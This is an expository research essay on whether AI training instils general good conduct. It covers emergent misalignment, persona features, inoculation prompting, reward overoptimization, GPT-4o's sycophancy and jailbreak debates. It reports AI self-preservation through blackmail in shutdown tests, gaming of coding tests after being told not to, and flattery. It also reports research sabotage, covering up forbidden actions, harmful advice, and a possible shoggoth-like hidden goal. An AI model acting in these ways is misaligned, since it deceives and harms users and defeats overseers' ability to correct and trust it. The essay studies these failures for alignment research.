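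Marks raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Such rewards conflict with the story that the Assistant is good, however many hopeful documents the model has read. Marks therefore thought in 2025 that the documents might help only a little. By 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah were recommending that developers add such documents, along with training methods that keep a rewarded action from implying a bad character.

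### Learning from earlier assistants

Newer base models start with a less blank character because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts. janus, a pseudonymous writer on language-model personas, argues that these transcripts influence later models more than any particular discussion of alignment does. Marks and colleagues also think that earlier chatbots affect the characters current models play, and that each generation may add to a shared concept of an AI assistant.

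The best-known early example, Bing's chatbot Sydney, was alarming. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts a two-hour conversation in which Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and urged him to leave his wife. janus considers the possibility that later base models would tend to imitate Sydney whenever they acted as chatbots. Developers could penalize every mention of Sydney, but this might teach a model to hide the resemblance, and its successors might learn from its transcripts that assistants have something to hide. janus would rather train a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain how it differs from Sydney.

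These transcripts make the role better described every year, but they also make agreement among assistants less informative. A model that has read another assistant's replies is like an observer in the biased coin example who copied the other's estimate. The models in Lu and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, so copying may explain some of the similarity between their Assistants.

### A familiar role and a natural abstraction

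A model can represent a role in great detail even if the role isn't a natural abstraction. Any model trained on enough English text will have a good representation of Sherlock Holmes, but a learner that never encountered the stories would have no basis for forming one. In the four-step argument, such a role has strong availability, but convergence only among learners trained on similar text.

Much of the Assistant is like Holmes. Particular companies chose its tone, disclaimers and habits of refusal, and could have chosen differently. nostalgebraist adds that even having it think of itself as an AI was a choice, though probably the right one. But the Assistant also has to find out what someone needs and provide it, as do people in many otherwise unrelated roles, such as interpreters, nurses and librarians. A learner that had read only about nurses might recognize the same pattern in librarians,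 which is the kind of redundancy a natural latent requires. The Assistant Axis led base models towards several helping professions, which is some evidence for such a pattern.

Researchers could separate the pattern of helpfulness from the modern assistant character by pretraining a model only on text from before 1950, which contains plenty of nurses and librarians but no chatbots. They could find the direction that distinguishes its helpful characters from equally sober but unhelpful ones, such as obstructive officials, and do the same in a modern base model. They could then compare the two directions using a map between the models fitted only on unrelated words. If the directions matched, chatbot transcripts couldn't explain the match. The researchers could repeat the comparison for characters who willingly accept correction. The older text would have obedient servants and soldiers, but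 perhaps nobody who welcomed a change to their own values.

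## Does fine-tuning attach to the general concept or to something narrower?

Even if a model represents good conduct clearly, training may attach its behaviour to something else. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) and checking how it behaves on unrelated tasks. For example, they could train it on a few thousand examples of bad advice about cars. This might make the model worse in every area if it represents good and bad conduct as general concepts, but it should change little besides what the model says about cars if the model has only separate habits.

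### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

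Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on nearly the same code, but changed the request so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model therefore seems to have generalized from what the code implied about its author rather than from the code itself.

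This control doesn't work in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder when the code had no educational excuse, but this small difference didn't show up in what the model wrote.

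Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect well beyond code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on wrong answers in one of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

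Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers and saw no examples of bad advice written by anyone else, yet it became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Bad conduct in general seems to have a short description length, given what the model already knows.

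### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had grown most on the test questions, and then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of these had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

They named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In pretraining text it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it responded to role-play jailbreaks. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also gave early warning of misalignment, since it was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

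Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and their effects differed from those of the toxic persona feature. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas a satire feature did cause factual errors. So even in this study, which gives the best evidence for a single controlling feature, the researchers could change parts of bad conduct separately.

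Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with directions for particular character traits, which they call persona vectors. Developers can add or subtract a vector to strengthen or weaken its trait, much as Stolfo and colleagues did with instructions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also measure how far a training example would move a model along a trait's vector, and so flag examples likely to change the model's character. Adding the vector during training and then removing it can prevent the change, because the model no longer has to move in that direction itself to fit the examples.

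According to Nadaf, Chen's team reported that steering at a single layer doesn't always stop a model from acquiring a trait, and that negative traits tend to change together. The second limitation is inconvenient for anyone who wants to adjust only one trait, but we should expect it if models have a fairly general representation of bad character.

Different kinds of bad training also seem to move a model in much the same direction. Nadaf describes a 2025 study in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues measured the average difference in activity between each misaligned model and the model it was fine-tuned from. The cosine between these differences, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one such direction cut a model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it from two models trained on other data eliminated 90%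 and 78% of their misalignment.

All these models began as copies of one released model, so their agreement is good evidence that different training sets act on the same structure, but not that different learners would develop that structure. The same is true of *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), in which three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shared three of their five most important attention heads.

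Nadaf looked for the structure in the ordinary Qwen model, before any bad training. The model processed the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the replies were identical, any difference in activity had to come from how the model represented the speaker. The directions computed from these differences overlapped by about 51% across four unrelated subjects, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

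Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing random directions during fine-tuning made almost no difference. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf concedes that the removal may have left the model unable to portray any bad character, and that the structure might come from post-training instead of pretraining.

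### Why the wider change may be easier to learn

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a remarkably small change to a model. One of their datasets, as *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes it, pairs 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice with good answers to the same questions. Wang and colleagues report that the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters, and that changing a single weight matrix W in the simplest possible way was enough:

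W′ = W + baᵀ

For any input x, a rank-one update adds b(a·x) to the weight matrix's output. The added vector is always a multiple of b, and the input affects only its size and sign. Such a small change can encode little about how to be bad in many different ways, so the model must already have learned most of this before fine-tuning.

Bad conduct in general can also be simpler to learn than bad conduct in one area. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical". When every training question is medical, both rules fit the data equally well, so training doesn't reward a model for learning the extra condition. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) cites Turner's team for the related suggestion that the general solution is more stable.

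Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing how fast a model learned at each stage of training could steer it into the narrower solution. They tried 29 schedules on one model and one subject. None fitted the training data as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. A narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find it easily.

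Some bad training has fairly narrow effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored zero for misalignment on the main test, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Nadaf also describes an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless ways of gaming a task. Coding examples alone taught the models to game tasks with almost no wider effect, while varied examples in ordinary language caused broad misalignment. We should expect this result if models learn the simplest rule that fits their training data, because a condition such as "only when coding" fits varied data less well.

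### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting prevents much of the spread without changing the bad responses in the training data. Before fine-tuning, developers add to each example a prompt that openly asks for the unwanted trait. They then use the fine-tuned model without that prompt.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish in all capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

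They then fine-tuned models on insecure code and on examples of gaming a task, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Broad misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of flaws did not.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the examples less surprising. In standard training, an example's push on the score of the correct next word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model gives sabotage a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If a prompt asking for sabotage raises the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1, so the example changes the model much less.

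We can also see this through the earlier example of the consultant and the forum user. A bad answer that nobody asked for is much more likely to come from a malicious character than from a decent one. When ordered to be malicious, an obedient assistant and a malicious one might give the same answer, so that answer is only weak evidence about which one gave it.

This suggests that models distinguish being bad from complying with a request to be bad, which would be some evidence for a general concept of instruction-following. But a looser association can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" worked almost as well as an explicit statement about Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well. A model may only need to expect the behaviour, even without being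 asked for it.

Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally, and some prompts brought the misalignment back, even "You write secure code". The models may still have learned to be bad, but only under certain conditions. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only when training on written examples, so their results don't show whether it works with reinforcement learning.

### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

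Good examples can quickly undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on 120 good answers about health instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

This shows that a narrow set of good examples can have broad effects, but the model had been well behaved until the bad training shortly before, so the new training may only have restored its old character. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so some effects of the bad training remained.

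Improving a model beyond its usual standard is harder. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses serious misbehavior by Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes occurred in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of good examples and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

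| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples of the right action, in situations very like the tests, reduced misconduct by only a third, probably because many of the replies ignored the chance to do wrong. An assistant that rejects blackmail on principle and one that never notices the opportunity could write the same reply, so the examples don't determine which kind of assistant the model learns to be.

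The advice examples had a larger effect, although they were much less like the tests. The user in these examples is tempted to break a rule or get around oversight, and Claude only gives advice. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. In the final preparation step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

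Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit with many other situations. The model that learned from advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests brought no improvement on that measure. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, which by itself would suggest that it had learned something general, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

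The study's appendix reports the converse of inoculation. Training on good replies reduced misconduct more when the replies followed a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, presumably because a good reply is more surprising after such a prompt and so changes the model more.

Good conduct can therefore spread, but it seems to need better examples than bad conduct does. This may be largely because the bad examples were more surprising, since GPT-4o would rarely write a security flaw unprompted, whereas Claude would usually have given a polite refusal anyway. The two sets of experiments are also hard to compare. GPT-4o already misbehaved so rarely on Betley's questions that it had little room to improve, while Anthropic designed its dilemmas to elicit misconduct.

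Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, has considered whether there could also be an "emergent alignment", in which training a model to behave well in a narrow domain makes it better in general. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, Claude gave a lower chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A model that had a general concept of honesty, and acted on it, wouldn't favour its developer in this way.

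Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less hopeful about the company's methods. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov's results are compatible with this, because they come from a few fictional dilemmas and one audit, mostly on older and smaller models. They show that better training data can make training generalize further, but not that it usually generalizes far enough.

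### Good, helpful, or a certain kind of character

When fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly, the model might be generalizing from the harm in the examples, their unhelpfulness, or the sort of character who would write them. Bad medical advice is consistent with all three explanations. Tan and colleagues separated them with a dataset about taste, in which the assistant says, for instance, that its favourite music is out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless and respond properly to the question, but training on them still led to some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

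This result is difficult to explain if training attaches to a concept of harm or of helpfulness. It makes more sense if the model in effect infers what kind of speaker would give such answers, as the persona selection model implies. Tan and colleagues think the model detects malice even in these answers. A simpler possibility is that training on odd tastes moves the model away from its usual Assistant character, and that many of the other characters it can simulate are worse.

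In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both ideas in four open models. Bad fine-tuning weakened features connected with being an assistant and strengthened others connected with jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. But moving away from the Assistant persona can't be the whole explanation, because removing only the part of Nadaf's directions that didn't overlap with the Assistant Axis still prevented all the misalignment.

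Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In fiction, a villain who poisons a rival is often also a liar who wants to rule the world. Real wrongdoing is much less uniform, and a mechanic who gives careless advice about brakes probably has no wish to rule the world. The models may therefore misbehave so broadly because of the conventions of storytelling. If so, their "bad character" is closer to a cultural invention than to a natural category, and a learner without our stories might not have it.

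If bad fine-tuning selects a character, which one it selects depends on the dataset. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and hostility to humanity. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and used matched good examples as a control for 12 of the datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code led to more talk of control and violations of privacy, and training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations.

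Other researchers explain the spread without appealing to a character. One proposal Nadaf mentions is that fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more closely and perceive hostile intent more readily. Another is that changing one feature also changes others that the network stores nearby. This second proposal predicts broad effects even if the model has no general concept of good or bad. But it fits less easily with inoculation, where training on the same replies has very different effects depending on a sentence placed before them.

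A model can be helpful without behaving well. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, this version showed no general malice, but it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. After that fine-tuning, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Refusal training therefore neither caused the broad misalignment nor protected against it. Better pretraining text didn't protect models either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad advice, and all of them became misaligned, including the one pretrained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI.

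In Kutasov's experiments, good conduct depended partly on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who want a model to act on a general concept of good conduct may instead get one that knows how Claude should behave but doesn't always identify as Claude.

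The same study gives a small indication of how values and corrigibility interact. After training on advice about users' dilemmas, the model accepted being shut down in the blackmail test, explaining that blackmail is manipulative and that the company's leaders had made a legitimate decision. The model behaved corrigibly but for ethical reasons, and its training examples had included users tempted to get around oversight. Such a model might resist a shutdown it judged illegitimate, whereas Harms would want it to comply even then.

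## Do helpfulness and values hold together under strong optimization?

A hard search for the most helpful answer tends to find answers that the model overrates, even if the model's concept of helpfulness fits ordinary conversations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the example of a model that gives answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% and answer C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because a superficial feature of C raises its score. Someone who checked a few dozen ordinary answers would see almost only A and B, which the scores rank correctly. But a system trained to get the highest possible score would learn to give C, the worst of the three.

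### Picking the best of many answers

How badly a search goes wrong depends on how common large errors are. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error,

S = V + X

where V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system generates 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 4.58. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that, and the chosen answer has an expected true value of about 2.3. The score is twice what it should be, but the answer is still better than about 99% of the others.

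Now suppose the errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This curve is also bell-shaped, but an error above 10 occurs about once in 200 answers, whereas under the normal distribution it would practically never occur. The expected true value of the chosen answer is then very different:

| Answers searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
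| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a small set helps, but the gain disappears as the set grows large. The highest score among 1,000 answers is typically about 27, and nearly all of it is error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

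The example also supports Carlsmith's view that errors in a concept do less harm when a system uses the concept as a filter than when it uses it as a target. With the same heavy-tailed errors, a system that picked at random among answers scoring above 2 would get an average true value of about 0.8, far more than the system that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

Developers often try to prevent these failures by penalizing a model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a useless answer scores a million. A model that gave it once in 100,000 requests would raise its average score by 10 while otherwise behaving as before, so the penalty would be tiny.

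They also scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. That would be reassuring if the errors were independent of true value, but they probably aren't.

In one of their counterexamples, true value is again standard normal, but errors affect only middling answers (those with a true value between −1 and 1) and have a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in 800 is middling but scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6. A system that looks for very high scores will therefore find middling answers, even though the errors are normal and average zero. Something similar could happen with a rater who judges excellent answers accurately but sometimes greatly overrates ordinary ones.

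### What researchers have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models. They used the larger model's score as the "gold" measure of quality.

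The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the system picked the best of n answers, the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. They note that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, since the gold score would then always rise with the smaller model's score.

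Strong optimization against an inaccurate reward model doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model adds the same amount to every score, it is inaccurate but still ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of searching for high-scoring answers does any harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer.

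More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data helps. They proved that, under simple assumptions, the improvement in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is how far the model may move from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.1 and K is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit only from about 3.3 to 4.9 standard deviations.

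They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold measure, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M itself fitted almost as well in some tests.

This bears on whether a model can simply pick out the concept of quality. The proof treats each answer's quality as unrelated to every other's, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. A reward model with a good general concept of quality should need far less data than this assumption implies, yet real reward models improved at about the rate the theory predicts. But the fitted curves include a free constant, which could hide a large head start from pretraining.

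### Flattery

Users' approval is a natural proxy for helpfulness, but the two diverged in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

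Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. Flattery can therefore raise both the thumbs-up rate in training and the model's popularity in a trial.

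The testers' unease suggests that people still had a concept of helpfulness that the new model violated, and that the problem was how helpfulness was measured. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process.

### Gaming tests

Developers who train a model to write code often reward it for passing automated tests. The model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test cases. Researchers can measure this by setting tasks that have no honest solution, so that a model can pass only by cheating.

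*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which two models cheated on such tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, no special instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

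The newer model cheated less in every comparison, but it still cheated on one coding task in five after being told not to. It is unlikely that the model misunderstood the instruction, which was simple and lowered the rate considerably. More likely, training had rewarded passing tests so strongly that the instruction only partly offset the effect. The tasks were designed to tempt the model to cheat, so the rates don't indicate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

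Flattery and test-gaming are both failures of helpfulness that look like success on the proxy, but test-gaming is easier to detect. A programmer can read the code and see that it doesn't solve the problem, whereas a flattered user may never find out that their business plan was bad.

### Values trained through a judge

Values have no automated tests, so developers who want to train them at scale often need a judge, which may be another language model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on the effects of training with such a judge, although its judge assessed medical and scientific answers rather than moral conduct.

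Researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, using a cheap language model to judge which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one both graded the model on separate medical questions, using criteria written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, dropping more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps.

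Yang and colleagues attribute this largely to criteria that recur across many questions, such as "well-organized". A model can learn to satisfy that criterion by starting every answer with a tidy summary, regardless of the answer's content. Randomly ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step made such shortcuts less reliable and reduced the decline, but scores on science questions still fell by 16 to 18 points. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were merely stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would not have fallen while the other judge's rose.

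Training on a proxy can make a model's answers look better while making them less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on a proxy for good legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on questions it hadn't seen in training, while its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

When a judge is used to train values into a model, we should expect the judge's scores to diverge from those values in the same way. A list of criteria for compassion might include acknowledging a person's distress, and a model could learn to open every reply with sympathy while giving careless advice. The judge may also favor some values over others, like the reward models that ranked love or freedom higher depending on which pretrained model they came from. But none of these experiments measured this divergence directly for moral values. That would be harder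 than in medicine, because people disagree about what a gold standard for justice would contain, while physicians can write criteria that most of their colleagues would accept.

### Failures on unusual inputs

A search can also come from outside the model, as when people try many prompts until one jailbreaks an assistant. They are in effect looking for cases where the assistant's behaviour doesn't match the intended concept.

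Andréoletti (2026), in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that successful jailbreaks are evidence against the view that values are easy to instil because models already represent them. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule that appears throughout pretraining text, and developers have spent years reinforcing it. If models naturally acted on human values, this should be one of the first rules they got right. Yet they still break it when a harmful request takes an unusual form, even though they apparently recognize the harm. Andréoletti concludes that training taught them narrower rules that happen to produce refusals in familiar cases.

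Marks and colleagues interpret some of these failures differently. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply. The model probably hasn't learned that the Assistant is happy to help anyone who types such a string. Marks and colleagues think the string exploits a flaw in the network, which then simulates the Assistant badly. They compare this to changing how a character acts by getting the author drunk. On this account, the model's concept of the Assistant remains intact.

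Commenters on Andréoletti's essay offered two other explanations. Some prompts make the model play another character, so the Assistant's values haven't changed, but the Assistant is no longer the one answering. Others give the Assistant a false story in which helping would be right. A model that falls for such a story is gullible, but the story could only work on a model with some grasp of right and wrong. Another commenter replied that we would call a person unethical if someone talked them into a murder they knew was wrong.

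Andréoletti accepted that it makes more sense to ask whether a character is aligned than whether a whole model is, but replied that safety depends on the whole system. Developers need a character that is well-behaved and stays in control when people try to dislodge it. Andréoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence that the character doesn't stay in control, and weaker evidence that it isn't well-behaved.

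In the four-step argument, jailbreaks are good evidence that robustness fails. They are weak evidence about availability, since a model can represent harm well and still help to cause it. Researchers could partly determine why robustness fails by checking whether a model's internal signal for harm is still active when it complies with a jailbreak. If it is, the concept is no longer guiding the model's behaviour. If it isn't, the concept doesn't cover the unusual request.

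### Goals outside the Assistant

The failures discussed so far concern what the Assistant does, but a network under heavy post-training might also acquire goals that don't belong to the Assistant or any other character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters. For example, game-playing systems have learned superhuman chess and Go from scratch, without training on any text.

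Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own. On the operating system view, the network is like a neutral simulator, and every goal belongs to a character inside the simulation. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant only while doing so serves its own goals. If the shoggoth view is right, even a thorough understanding of the Assistant wouldn't be enough to predict what the system will do.

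The router view lies in between. On this view, post-training creates a fairly simple mechanism that selects which character responds. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to be losing interest, and to stay with any character that holds their attention. One user might end up with a flirt and another with a conspiracy theorist. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

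Deception could arise in the same way. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, so a test of each character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

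A router would probably be less dangerous than a shoggoth. Its goal would be close to whatever post-training rewarded, so developers could guess that goal, and the router might stop working in unfamiliar situations. But it would be another way for a proxy to take over, and developers wouldn't find it by examining the Assistant's values.

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that is hard to explain if the network only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude must do. Heads meant an easy probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant a seriously harmful request. The message ended just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The pattern held on average over 50 versions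 with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

So post-training changed more than what the Assistant says. A shoggoth with preferences like the Assistant's would explain this, but so would a network that has learned to write stories in which things go well for the Assistant. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment favours any of these views much. It does make the strictest version of the operating system view unlikely.

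They expect that much larger amounts of post-training will create more opportunities for goals to form outside the Assistant. The risk should be greatest for tasks that no human-like character could do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. But post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making the Assistant's character noticeably less useful for predicting behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking*, the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. That is mildly reassuring, though the goals of a router that pursued exactly what training rewarded might not look unexpected.

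### Noticing and correcting the split

Instruction-following probably gives people more chances to notice that a system's concept has diverged from theirs, because they can compare the result with the instruction. If the paint factory's manager asks for a coating that withstands 300 °C, someone can test a sample in an oven. There is no such test for a system told to do whatever is best for the region, and the system would evaluate its own success using the same faulty concept.

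This advantage shrinks when the principal can't judge the result. GPT-4o's users couldn't, and many of them approved of what they got. The advantage also depends on the system obeying corrections, but Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks after being told not to.

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and restored the old model in about 24 hours. This was possible because GPT-4o did nothing to prevent it. A more capable system might resist being replaced, whether it had slightly wrong values or cared only about its latest instruction.

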